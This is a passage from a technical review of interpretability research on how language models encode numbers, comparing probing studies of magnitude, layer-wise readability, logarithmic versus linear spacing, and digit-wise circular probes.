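They found similar errors in four other models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also trained probes to predict the spread of the model's sampled answers. On synthetic sequences, the predicted ranges meant to contain 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's answers contained 90.5% to 91.3% of them. As with the scientific papers, precision on synthetic text did not reliably predict precision elsewhere. When they applied probes trained on synthetic sequences to real data, such as monthly passenger counts, the ranges contained only 67.7% of the answers. Training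 on real data raised this to 88.5%.

### Decimals and negative numbers

Most probing studies use positive whole numbers. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues, 2025) also tested decimals and negative numbers. It used commercial embedding services from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which return one vector for a whole text, rather than hidden states. Companies train these embedding models further so that similar texts get similar vectors, and users cannot see their internal layers, so the results may not carry over to the hidden states of a model that writes text.

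Davies and colleagues fitted linear models to up to 500 numbers at a time and predicted raw values, not logarithms. They varied the number of digits and recorded the best and worst R² for each of seven models:

| Numbers | Lowest R² of each model |
|---|---|
| Decimals from 0 to 1, with 1 to 20 decimal places | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Decimals from −1 to 1, with 1 to 20 decimal places | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Positive and negative whole numbers of up to 20 digits | 0.48 to 0.95 |

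R² generally fell as the decimals got longer, even though the extra digits barely change a number's value. If the vectors reflect only magnitude, the one for 0.48120937 should be almost the same as the one for 0.4812. Google's model had the lowest score on whole numbers, and its readings became poor beyond seven digits.

Davies and colleagues describe an R² of 0.95 or more as high fidelity, but a score of 0.95 also allows large errors. For decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1, it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.065. Knowing only the first decimal place would give an R² of 0.99. For numbers spread evenly on both sides of zero, knowing only the sign would give an R² of 0.75, well above the lowest score for Google's model, 0.48.

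The sign also strongly affected the vectors themselves. When Davies and colleagues analyzed numbers with mixed signs, the direction along which the vectors varied most mainly separated negative from positive numbers, and magnitude appeared mostly along the second direction. For positive decimals, the main direction accounted for at most 36% of the variation. They call the rest noise, but some of it may be information about individual digits. A linear probe can also ignore variation along other directions, so the 36% figure is weak evidence of how precisely a probe can read a number.

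### Newer and larger models

The precision figures for hidden states above come from models of at most 13 billion parameters. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 open models from five developers, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2. They studied single neurons, which are individual values inside a layer's MLP, rather than whole hidden states. For each model, they chose the neuron that best tracked a number's size on one part of the data and scored it on another.

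The correlation between this neuron and the number was between 0.68 and 0.98 in every model, far above chance, so magnitude information is not limited to small models. The result doesn't show how precise that information is, because even a correlation of 0.98 leaves about 4% of the variance unexplained, and Wu and colleagues do not use the neuron's activity to estimate the number and report a percentage error. A probe that combines many neurons would probably do better than any single neuron.

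Their choice of measure also affected which neurons they found. When they ranked neurons by correlation with the number, they found only those whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number grows. A neuron that responds most strongly to numbers around 50, and less to both 10 and 90, can have a correlation near zero while still carrying information about magnitude. With a curved fit, they found hundreds to thousands of such neurons in every model. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, many of them responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", which suggests that they track more than how the number is written.

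## Finding the layers and tokens that hold the magnitude

A probe reads a number more precisely from some layers and tokens than from others. To find the best ones, researchers fit hundreds of probes and map their scores by layer and token.

### Making the map

For a set of addition questions, researchers fit a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position, then arrange the scores in a grid by layer and position. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, so a prompt with 15 token positions needs 480 probes for each target.

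Longer numbers take more tokens, so the tenth token can be a digit in one question and a word in another. Researchers therefore match tokens by role, such as "last digit of the first number", instead of counting from the start of the text.

Each cell of the grid has its own probe, so good scores in two cells don't mean that the model represents the number the same way in both. To check that, researchers have to apply the probe from one cell to the activations in the other.

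### From the first layer to the last

Zhu and colleagues plotted their probes' predictions for the first number in each question at three layers of LLaMA-2-7B:

- At layer 0, the first layer, the predictions form horizontal bands according to the number of digits. A probe like this gives 1,050 and 9,800 nearly the same reading.
- At layer 10, the predictions lie close to the true values.
- At layer 30, the second-to-last layer, the predictions are noisy again.

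In both LLaMA-2 models, the probes are most precise in the middle layers, as measured by both mean squared error and accuracy within 1%. R² drops only slightly in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the number of digits alone gives an R² of about 0.99 on this dataset.

Zhu and colleagues conjecture from these plots that the model first estimates a number's size from how many tokens it has, and that later layers refine the estimate. They add that the refinement may lose some information, which would explain why the readings are never exact.

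The bands are weak evidence for this. If the hidden state at layer 0 carries the number of digits and little else, the best-fitting probe will produce bands whether or not later layers build on that information. The number of digits may even come from the position of the first number's last digit in the text, rather than from the number itself, because the same words always precede that number in these prompts.

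Several experiments could test the conjecture. Researchers could write some numbers with leading zeros, such as 0048. A length-based estimate would put this number in the thousands at layer 0, and later layers would have to bring it down to 48. Researchers could also fit probes only to numbers of one length, to see whether the earliest layers contain any information about value beyond length. The most direct test would remove the length information from the hidden state at layer 0. If a probe at layer 10 remained just as accurate, later layers would not be refining an earlier estimate.

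Llama 3.1 8B reads short numbers as single tokens and doesn't seem to go through a length-based stage for them. Chowdhury and colleagues found an R² close to 1 in its early layers. Length can't explain this, because for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 999, knowing only the number of digits gives an R² of about 0.27. The vector that the model looks up for each token probably already encodes the magnitude. If the conjecture is right, it describes how a model assembles a number from several tokens.

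Models seem to need several layers to encode the magnitude of longer numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* measured the mean squared error of magnitude probes across the layers of seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using numbers of 2 to 9 digits. The probes became accurate only after several layers. This agrees with the bands at layer 0, although Zhu and colleagues report a high R² from the first layer onwards.

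For numbers in scientific notation, the best layer is near the top of the model. One possible reason is that the model has to combine information from tokens that are further apart. The log-magnitude of 5.7 × 10² is a sum of two parts:

log₂(5.7 × 10²) = log₂ 5.7 + 2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 2.51 + 6.64 = 9.15

The probe reads at the exponent, where the model has to bring in the 5.7 from several tokens earlier and add the two parts on the right scale. The paper suggests that the result arrives too late to help the model compare the two numbers in the question. The best layer for the probe only roughly indicates when the result arrives, since probes on much earlier layers may do almost as well.

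### Building up the value digit by digit

The value also builds up across a number's tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on eight-digit numbers, probes could read the value so far (12, then 123, and so on) at every digit, but the share of readings within 1% of the true value fell as the number grew. It fell less in Mistral 7B than in the LLaMA-2 models.

It's natural to assume that longer numbers are harder because there are more digits to keep track of. However, the later digits hardly affect the log-magnitude. When a model reads a new digit d after a value p, the value becomes 10p + d, and its logarithm becomes:

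log₂(10p + d) = log₂ p + log₂ 10 + log₂(1 + d/10p)

The middle term is the same for every number. Only the last term depends on the new digit, and it shrinks quickly:

| Digits read | Value so far | log₂ of the value | Contribution of the new digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 3.585 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 123 | 6.943 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 1,234 | 10.269 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 12,345 | 13.592 | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 12,345,678 | 23.558 | 0.0000009 |

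An error of 1% is 0.014 on this scale. Each digit from the fourth onwards contributes less than that, so a probe that recovered the first three digits and the number's length would always be within 1%. The fall in accuracy must therefore come from the leading digits, which seem to become harder to read as the model processes later digits.

Memorisation may explain part of the fall, because the short values at the first few digits appear in both the training and test questions, while longer values rarely do.

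*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* found a similar loss in Llama 3.2 1B, which reads numbers in pieces of up to three digits. It put numbers of two to six pieces into BBC news articles and used sinusoidal probes to identify each piece from the hidden state at the last piece. The probes identified the second-to-last piece with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly in numbers of more than three pieces and was close to zero for a piece five tokens before the last. In a six-piece number, that is the leading piece, which, together with the number's length, almost entirely determines its magnitude. The model might still hold a rough magnitude in a form that these probes don't detect.

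The same paper also tested the tuned lens, a general-purpose method that translates a hidden state into a prediction of the model's next token. It could not recover number pieces more than two tokens back, and within that distance it was right only about half the time. The hidden states came from the same model, so how far back a number seems to persist depends partly on the probe.

A model could update its running value at each digit, as in the formula above, or recompute it from all the digits so far. Zhu and colleagues think Mistral 7B more likely recomputes it, because replacing the hidden state at one digit changed the answer as if only that digit had changed.

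### Tokens after the number

In Zhu and colleagues' map of LLaMA-2-7B, the cells where the first input number is readable form a rectangle that starts at the number's last digit and runs to the end of the prompt. The second number's rectangle starts later. Readings of the inputs are less precise at the last token of the prompt, where the model's answer is readable. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model stops keeping the inputs once it has worked out the answer. The inputs may instead still be there but be harder to separate from the answer.

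These prompts all have the same wording, which makes numbers from earlier in the prompt much easier to find. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested how much this matters in Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers up to four times. With bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe read both inputs at the last token with 96% to 100% accuracy. With varied word problems, it read a number's last digit perfectly at the digit itself but did no better than chance from three tokens later onward.

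Merin found that the digit was still present in the hidden state at the last token. Merin made 137 sets of ten prompts from 77 word problems, with the prompts in each set identical except for the last digit of one number. Subtracting the set's average hidden state from that of each prompt removed the effect of the wording. A probe fitted to the remaining differences identified the digit in new problems with 92% to 97% accuracy, compared with 15% to 23% for an ordinary probe. The gap was similar in two Qwen2.5 models and a larger Ouro model.

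The experiment tracked only the last digit, which hardly affects a number's magnitude, so a rough magnitude might be easier to read in varied text. The experiment does show that a model can keep a number that an ordinary probe misses. A model can also keep information that doesn't matter for the answer. Merin could read an irrelevant number, and even a colour word such as "red", at the last token in the same way.

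### Where the answer becomes readable

Zhu and colleagues' probes for the model's own answer, fitted at the last token, had a high R² at every layer. This doesn't mean that the model has worked out the sum by the first layer. The two inputs always have the same number of digits, so that number can be determined from the length of the whole prompt. For correct sums, the number of digits alone gives an R² of about 0.996.

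Studies that hold the number of digits constant find the answer in much later layers. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions with three-digit answers and probed for the answer's hundreds digit at the equals sign. The accuracy of the best probes rose steadily with depth and levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five of the model's 26 layers. Probes could already read the input digits at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy. Sun and colleagues take this gap as a sign that their probes weren't doing the addition themselves, since a probe that could add would have found the answer's hundreds digit at layer 5 too. The gap isn't conclusive evidence, because learning to add from the 560 training examples is harder than learning to read a digit.

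Their linear probe, which predicted the digit as a quantity and rounded it, did poorly at every layer. This doesn't rule out a magnitude line for the answer, because a prediction counted as correct only if it rounded to the exact digit. A probe with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1 would be right only 38% of the time, but its R² would be about 0.8.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found an even later rise in Gemma 4 12B, a newer model with 48 layers. For sums and differences up to 99, the answer was only weakly readable at the last token until around layer 35, where accuracy rose sharply. The model's representation of the answer was most stable between layers 42 and 44. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar order for subtraction. At the final token, the two inputs appeared at layers 20 and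 26 on average, and the correct result appeared around layers 35 to 38 for large numbers or 25 to 30 for small ones.

When Gemma 4 12B multiplies, Juan and colleagues found that probes could read the product's rough magnitude before its exact value. At layers where one probe could rarely identify the exact product, it often narrowed the choice to a few candidates, and another probe could already tell roughly where the product fell within the whole range. This resembles the refinement that Zhu and colleagues proposed for input numbers. However, any reading that gradually sharpens will be roughly right before it is exactly right, so the order alone doesn't show that the model starts from an estimate.

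### Moving a probe from one layer to another

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tested whether layers represent numbers in the same format by fitting a sinusoidal probe on one layer and applying it to the others. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe from one middle layer worked well on both nearby and distant layers, except the first and last. The paper also fitted probes on all layers but one and tested them on the omitted layer. When the omitted layer was a middle one, accuracy was close to 100% in six models from three families.

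The numbers ran from 0 to 999, each a single token, and the probes read each number at its own position, so its starting vector can persist through the model in the residual stream. When the paper probed the separate parts of Llama 3.2 1B's layers, it found that the residual stream is mostly responsible for keeping the format consistent. The outputs of attention largely broke the wave pattern, and the MLPs partly restored it. But the starting vector's persistence can't be the whole explanation, because then the probes should also work on the first layer, and they don't.

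The paper suggests that the middle layers represent a number with a few waves, while the first and last layers use many, though one figure caption gives the opposite pattern. The last layer may use many waves because the model chooses its output there, so every token has to be easy to tell apart from the others. The middle layers don't have to meet this requirement.

### Lost information or a different format

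The decline in Zhu and colleagues' readings at late layers could mean that the model has lost part of the number, or that the number is still there in a form that a linear probe reads badly. The second explanation fits better for single-token numbers. Chowdhury and colleagues' linear probes for these numbers became gradually less accurate after layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. But sinusoidal probes identify the exact number with over 90% accuracy at most layers, including late ones, of the models they have been tried on, so the activations there still contain its magnitude.

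Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the number becomes entangled with information about the surrounding text. Their method would exaggerate this effect because they fitted 4,096 weights to only 4,500 examples. Under textbook assumptions, least squares then makes errors more than three times as large as the best possible weighted sum would. A little extra variation from the context could therefore cause a visible decline, even if the number stayed on the same line. Fitting the same probes to ten times as many sequences would show how much of the decline remains.

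*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* also gives some reason to doubt that late layers lose the magnitude. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the distances between numbers' hidden states matched the distances between the numbers on a logarithmic scale worst in the early layers and best in the later ones. But this measures the overall arrangement of a small set of numbers, which can become more orderly even while individual readings become noisier.

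The answer can also persist in directions that contribute little to choosing the next token. At layer 43 of Gemma 4 12B, Juan and colleagues found 22 directions that control the model's answer, and separated out the nine that the output layer uses to choose the next digit. From the other 13 alone, they could identify the number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

For the multi-digit numbers that Zhu and colleagues studied, the question is still open. The model has to gather their leading digits through attention, and later layers may obscure them. Small neural networks did no better than linear probes in their study, which is weak evidence against a change to a curved format. Zhu and colleagues guess that late layers still hold the number but use other directions to produce the output.

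Merin's method of subtracting the average of near-identical prompts could help settle this, because it removes the clutter that the context adds. If the leading digits of an eight-digit number became readable again at layer 30, the decline would be due to clutter, whereas if they stayed hard to read, some of the signal would probably have faded. Both may happen in the same model. In Ouro-2.6B, the last digit was far more readable with Merin's method than with an ordinary probe, but its accuracy still fell from 92% after the first pass through the layers to 72–78% after later passes.

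## Deciding whether the internal scale is linear or logarithmic

The debate over whether models represent numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale mixes the question of whether a weighted sum of the hidden state can recover a number's value with the question of how far apart the hidden states for different numbers are. An accurate linear probe shows that the value can be recovered, but not how the hidden states are spaced.

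### What each scale predicts

On a linear scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 110. On a logarithmic scale, distance depends on the ratio, so 10 and 20 are about seven times as far apart as 100 and 110.

| Pair | Distance on a linear scale | Distance on a log₂ scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 20 and 100 | 80 | 2.32 |
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 0.14 |

A linear probe can read a number's raw value even when the distances between hidden states look logarithmic. Suppose a model stored log₂ x in one entry of the hidden state and x/10,000 in another. The hidden states for 10 and 20 would differ by 1 in the first entry and by 0.001 in the second, so the distances between hidden states for numbers up to 1,000 would look almost purely logarithmic. A probe could still recover the raw value exactly by multiplying the second entry by 10,000.

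If the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B held only a single logarithmic scale, a linear probe for the raw value could reach an R² of only about 0.75 on numbers spread evenly up to 999. Chowdhury and colleagues got close to 1 in the early layers, so those layers must hold something more, perhaps the separate digits.

### Number lines from principal components

To study the spacing between numbers, researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA does not use the numbers' values, so it cannot impose a scale. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) applied it to the input embeddings of eight versions of ALBERT, an older Google model. The numbers from 1 to 100 formed a horseshoe, roughly in order, with the larger numbers closer together.

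They also looked at the words "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion". In all eight versions, the words fell in the right order along the first component, generally with the shortest gap between "hundred" and "thousand". A logarithmic scale would produce this short gap, because a thousand is ten times a hundred, while each later word is a thousand times the one before. On a linear scale, the gap between "billion" and "trillion" would be far larger than the others. Because these are words, the number of digits cannot explain the spacing.

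AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for the same compression in the hidden states of six models. They put numbers from 1 to 20 and from narrow bands around higher powers of ten into prompts that repeat each number after an equals sign. They recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign, where the model is about to repeat the final number. They then reduced the hidden states at each layer to one dimension and reported the layer where that dimension explained the most variation.

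Their scaling index, β, describes how the gaps between the bands grow:

gap between band i and band i + 1 ≈ α · βⁱ

Each band is about ten times larger than the one before, so the gaps between bands are equal on a logarithmic scale (β = 1) and grow tenfold at each step on a linear scale (β = 10). A β below 1 means the scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

| Model | β with PCA | Rank correlation with PCA | β with partial least squares |
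|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.96 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.93 |

With PCA, every index is far closer to 1 than to 10. The rank correlation measures how well positions on the line follow the order of the numbers. It is only 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B, so that model's index is weak evidence about its scale.

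The last column comes from partial least squares, which finds the direction that varies most closely with a chosen target. AlQuabeh and colleagues used the raw numbers as the target, so the largest band dominates the fit. The resulting direction tends to separate that band from the rest, which stretches the last gap and raises β. Five of the six values in this column still show compression by the paper's own benchmark of 10 for a linear scale, although the paper concludes that only PCA reveals it. The exception, Mistral 7B, has a standard deviation of more than 8.

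A more serious problem is that a number's length could produce the same result. Each band has roughly one more digit than the one before, so a model that tracked only length would also show equal gaps. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues ran the experiment on random strings of letters with matching lengths. In Pythia, the letter strings had a β of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.89, almost the same as for the numbers. In Mistral 7B, the strings were also well ordered, and they were more compressed than the numbers.

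AlQuabeh and colleagues report that one dimension captured 31% to 60% of the variation for numbers and only 16% to 24% for letters. Numbers seem to form a clearer line than letters, but the spacing along that line could come from the numbers' lengths rather than their values. Testing numbers that all have the same length would separate the two explanations.

### Comparing all the distances at once

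*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* measures distances between numbers in the whole hidden state instead of along one direction. It tests 26 numbers: 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. The preprint's sole author, independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

The method, representational similarity analysis, has four steps:

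1. Put each number into five sentences, such as "The number 20 is a quantity", and average its five hidden states at one layer.
2. Measure the distance between these averages for each of the 325 pairs of numbers.
3. Calculate the difference between the two numbers in each pair, and the difference between their logarithms.
4. Compare how well each difference predicts the measured distances.

Each prediction of the distances has only a slope and a constant to fit, so this method avoids the overfitting that affected the paper's probes.

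Logarithmic distance predicted the measured distances much better than linear distance did. At the best layers of Llama 3 8B, R² was 0.83 to 0.88 for logarithmic distance and 0.14 to 0.32 for linear distance, and the rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 and 0.51 to 0.69, respectively. Linear distance did not fit better at any of the 16 upper layers tested in Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. Logarithmic distance also fit better in Qwen2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, but less closely, with an R² of at most 0.54 outside the final layer. It fit Llama 3 8B about as well without instruction tuning as with it, so the geometry appears to form during the initial training on text.

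The paper also fits a curve that can take any shape between linear and logarithmic:

distance ≈ a + b · |n₁^β − n₂^β|

This β is the Stevens exponent, named after the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and differs from the index that AlQuabeh and colleagues use. The scale is linear when β is 1 and becomes logarithmic as β approaches 0. The fitted value was about 0.01. At that value, 10 and 20 are 7.1 times as far apart as 100 and 110, compared with 7.3 times on an exact logarithmic scale. All three model families gave the same value, which may reflect a real similarity, or the fit may have stopped at the lowest exponent its settings allowed.

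These results are good evidence that the distances are compressed, but weaker evidence that the compression is exactly logarithmic. The paper acknowledges that many other smoothly flattening curves would give similar rank correlations, and that the result does not show the model stores a logarithm as a single quantity.

### The supposed conflict with linear probes

The same paper presents its result as settling a dispute with Zhu and colleagues over whether the scale is linear. The two findings disagree less than this implies, because Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted log₂ x. The paper reconciles the findings by suggesting that linear probes can follow a logarithmic curve because it is nearly straight over short stretches, but this explanation is unnecessary for probes that predict the logarithm.

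AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that Zhu and colleagues' linear probes struggled to recover exact values because the underlying scale is not linear, especially for large numbers. However, those probes predicted the logarithm of each number, which already allows for logarithmic spacing. A logarithmic scale also can't by itself explain why fewer readings fell within 1% of the true value as numbers grew longer, because an error of a given size on that scale is the same percentage error for any number.

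A disagreement does remain between a magnitude scale and separate digits, and the 26 numbers in Cacioli's preprint are poorly suited to resolving it.

### Round numbers and shared digits

The study could miss a strong periodic pattern because 15 is the only number above 10 in its set that doesn't end in 0. A model that tracked the units digit on a circle, with a period of 10, would put 16 of the 26 numbers at the same position. Cacioli planned a test for leftover periodic structure, to be run only if the R² of the fitted curves fell below 0.20 at most layers. That didn't happen, so Cacioli did not run it. A good logarithmic fit does not rule out a periodic code alongside it, since even an R² of 0.88 leaves 12% of the variation in distance unexplained.

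Roundness could also inflate the apparent effect of magnitude. In Wennberg and Henter's maps of ALBERT, numbers ending in 0 lie nearer the middle than their neighbours, and 100 stands out in particular. In Cacioli's set, every number below 10 is non-round and almost every number above 10 is round. If newer models also treat round numbers differently, that difference would add to the distance between the set's small and large numbers.

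Numbers can also be similar as strings. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) measures this with edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. By this measure, 10 is as close to 110 as to 20, because either change takes one edit.

They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from edit distance and from a distance based on logarithms, which works out at one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The average R² across the models was:

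| Predictors of the similarity ratings | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic and edit distance | 0.73 |
| Linear and edit distance | 0.57 |
| Logarithmic distance only | 0.61 |
| Edit distance only | 0.21 |

Logarithmic distance again does better than linear distance, this time with all 1,000 numbers instead of a mostly round selection. But string similarity also matters, and its influence depends on the prompt. The R² for edit distance alone rose to 0.31 when the prompt marked the numbers as strings and fell to 0.16 when it marked them as integers.

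Ratings are a model's output, so they are only indirect evidence about its hidden states. Marjieh and colleagues therefore fitted linear probes to layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the prompt. The readings of a probe for the logarithmic distance between the two numbers had a correlation of 0.92 with that distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Some overlap is unavoidable because numbers close in value often share digits, but maps of the probe's readings also showed bands typical of string similarity.

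The same model also made mistakes that fit this mixture. Marjieh and colleagues asked which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration, for example whether 685 or 791 parts per million was closer to 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the option that shared more digits with the required concentration in 37% of three-digit questions and 47% of five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so in less than 1% of questions of either length.

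Cacioli's preprint partly answers Marjieh and colleagues. In its statistical breakdown of the distances between hidden states, log-magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variation and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%, so length alone is unlikely to produce the logarithmic pattern. But numbers of the same length can still differ in string similarity. For example, 785 shares two digits with 685 but only one with 791. A full answer would have to include edit distance in the breakdown and use numbers that are not mostly round.

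### Efficient coding

If the scale is close to logarithmic, the frequency of numbers in text may explain why. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* borrows the idea of efficient coding from neuroscience. A system with limited capacity cannot represent every value equally precisely, so it works best when common values are far apart and rare ones are close together. In the simplest version, the distance between n and n + 1 is proportional to how often n occurs. If frequency falls as 1/n, the position of n grows like the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which is approximately logarithmic.

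To check the frequencies, Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77, which would make 10 about six times as common as 100. Under a 1/n law, it would be ten times as common.

The paper treats this as close enough to 1/n to predict approximately logarithmic spacing. In the simplest version of the argument, however, an exponent of 0.77 implies a scale on which position grows as n^0.23. On that scale, 10 and 20 would be 4.6 times as far apart as 100 and 110, whereas the fitted curve gives 7.1 times. The frequencies could therefore explain why the scale is compressed, but not why it is compressed this strongly.

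The evidence for efficient coding is correlational, as the paper says. It reports skewed frequencies and compressed distances, but doesn't test whether changing the frequencies changes the distances. The compression might instead arise because 100 and 110 appear in more similar sentences than 10 and 20 do. A model that learns from context might then place 100 and 110 close together even if it had no shortage of capacity. Researchers could test efficient coding by training small models on text in which large numbers are as common as small ones.

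*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) used the same data to test a further prediction, that noise grows in proportion to the quantity being estimated, as it tends to in animals and people. Instead, the variation in each number's hidden state across the five sentences shrank slightly as numbers grew. Along the main direction of magnitude it shrank much more, and in the two instruction-tuned models the variation at 1,000 was about a quarter of the variation at 1.

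Cacioli concludes that the models share the geometry of biological number systems but not their noise. The noise comparison is harder to interpret than this suggests, because constant variation on a logarithmic scale already makes errors grow in proportion to the number. Overall, the variation declines only slightly as numbers grow, so it is close to constant. The larger decline along the magnitude direction fits efficient coding less well, because representations of common numbers vary more than those of rare ones.

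Cacioli suggests that common numbers vary more because they appear in more kinds of text, and reports a rank correlation of about 0.84 between a number's frequency and its variation. Small numbers are also more common, so the correlation cannot show whether frequency or size accounts for the variation. The variation comes from differences between five fixed sentences, so it is not noise in the usual sense.

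### Other tasks and ordinary text

The amount of compression may depend on what the model is doing with the number. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9 in prompts about counting, comparison, arithmetic and order. On a compressed scale, 8 and 9 should be more alike than 1 and 2. This held across these tasks in BERT. In Qwen2.5-Math, it held when the number completed a sentence such as "A number bigger than two is three", but not in the matching "smaller than" sentences. In both models, numbers further apart were reliably less alike, which a linear scale would also predict. Hu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math uses largely separate directions for different tasks, so a number line measured in one kind of prompt may not describe the others.

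The line is harder to find in ordinary web text. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) grouped numbers from OpenWebText by order of magnitude, from single digits up to hundreds of millions. Linear probes could partly recover the group in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, with a best test R² of 0.54 to 0.69. But the average hidden states for each group did not form a line. PCA needed four or five directions to capture 90% of the variation among them, and the groups did not appear in a clear order.

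This does not necessarily contradict the results from fixed sentences. In web pages, numbers in the thousands are often years and numbers in the millions are often populations or sums of money, so the groups that Bassi and Tomar compared probably differ in subject as well as size. Cacioli used the same five sentences for every number, which removes this difference. The activations for web text could still contain a logarithmic line that accounts for only a small part of their variation. Placing numbers of every size in the same varied passages would test whether the line is still there.

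## Recovering the exact number with digit and periodic probes

A linear probe for magnitude, whether its scale is linear or logarithmic, recovers a number only approximately. Other probes recover the exact number, either by reading each digit separately or by matching the number to a pattern of waves. An imprecise reading from a magnitude probe therefore doesn't show that the model represents the number imprecisely.

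### How a linear probe can miss an exact number

Suppose a hidden state represented each digit of 375 perfectly as a position on its own circle. A digit d would sit at an angle of 36° × d, and the hidden state would contain the cosine and sine of that angle. A probe that could compute the angles would recover the number exactly, but a linear probe can only multiply the cosines and sines by fixed weights and add them up. No such sum rises steadily from 0 to 9, because 9 is next to 0 on the circle.

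If all ten digits are equally common, the best weighted sum of the cosine and sine accounts for 63% of the variance in the digit and is typically off by 1.7. This error matters most in the hundreds digit, where it is multiplied by 100. For numbers from 0 to 999, the best linear probe would typically be off by about 174, even though the hidden state encodes the number exactly.

Real linear probes do much better than this. Chowdhury and colleagues' probes reached an R² close to 1 in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so those layers must hold more than one circle per digit. But the example shows that a probe's error can come from the shape of the encoding, not only from noise in it.

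The choice of target can also hide precise information. Zhu and colleagues' probes predict log₂ x, which barely changes with the last digits of a long number. Using information about those digits would therefore barely improve the fit, even if the hidden state contains it. This may be one reason why their small neural networks, trained on the same target, did no better than their linear probes.

### Reading each digit as an angle

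Levy and Geva fitted circular probes, which look for this kind of clock face. For each digit place at each layer, they fitted two rows of weights, P, that turn the hidden state h into a point on a plane. The weights make this total as small as possible:

Σ ‖Ph − (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))‖²

Here d is the true digit, and the double bars stand for the distance between the probe's point and the digit's place on the circle. To read a digit, they convert the point's angle back to a number from 0 to 9. The target for a 7 is at 252°, or (−0.31, −0.95). If the probe returns (−0.25, −0.80), the angle is about 253° and the reading is 7.02, which rounds to 7. The point is closer to the centre than the target is, but this doesn't affect the reading because only the angle is used.

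They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each whole number up to 2,000 as the entire prompt and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They fitted the probes on 1,800 randomly chosen numbers and tested them on the other 200, counting a prediction as correct only if every digit was right. Averaged over the layers from layer 3 onwards, accuracy was similar in the two models, at 0.91 in Llama 3 8B and 0.92 in Mistral 7B. At Mistral 7B's best layer, the probes read all 200 numbers correctly.

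The units digit is easy to read in Mistral 7B because it is the last token. The tens and hundreds digits are harder because attention has to bring them in from earlier tokens. Llama 3 8B has a single token for 375 and another for 385, and its tokenizer doesn't encode the fact that they share two digits. The probe can read a number it was not fitted on only if the model arranges these tokens systematically.

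Levy and Geva also tried to read the whole value as one angle on a circle with 2,000 steps, but this succeeded less than 1% of the time. They rightly conclude that such a reading is too imprecise for arithmetic. The digit probes did better partly because they tolerate more error. Digits on a circle of ten are 36° apart, so a reading can be off by up to 18° and still give the right digit, while a reading on the circle of 2,000 can be off by only 0.09°. If both probes had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 7°, each digit reading would be right about 99% of the time and the whole-value reading about 1% of the time.

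The results for other bases are better evidence that base 10 is special. A probe that computed digits from a precise magnitude should do almost equally well in base 9, 10 or 11, because a circle with nine or eleven steps tolerates nearly as much error as one with ten. But in bases 2 to 14 other than 10, accuracy was usually no higher than 0.2. Base 5 had the second-highest accuracy, well below that of base 10, possibly because a number's last digit in base 5 is its remainder after division by 5, which depends only on its last decimal digit.

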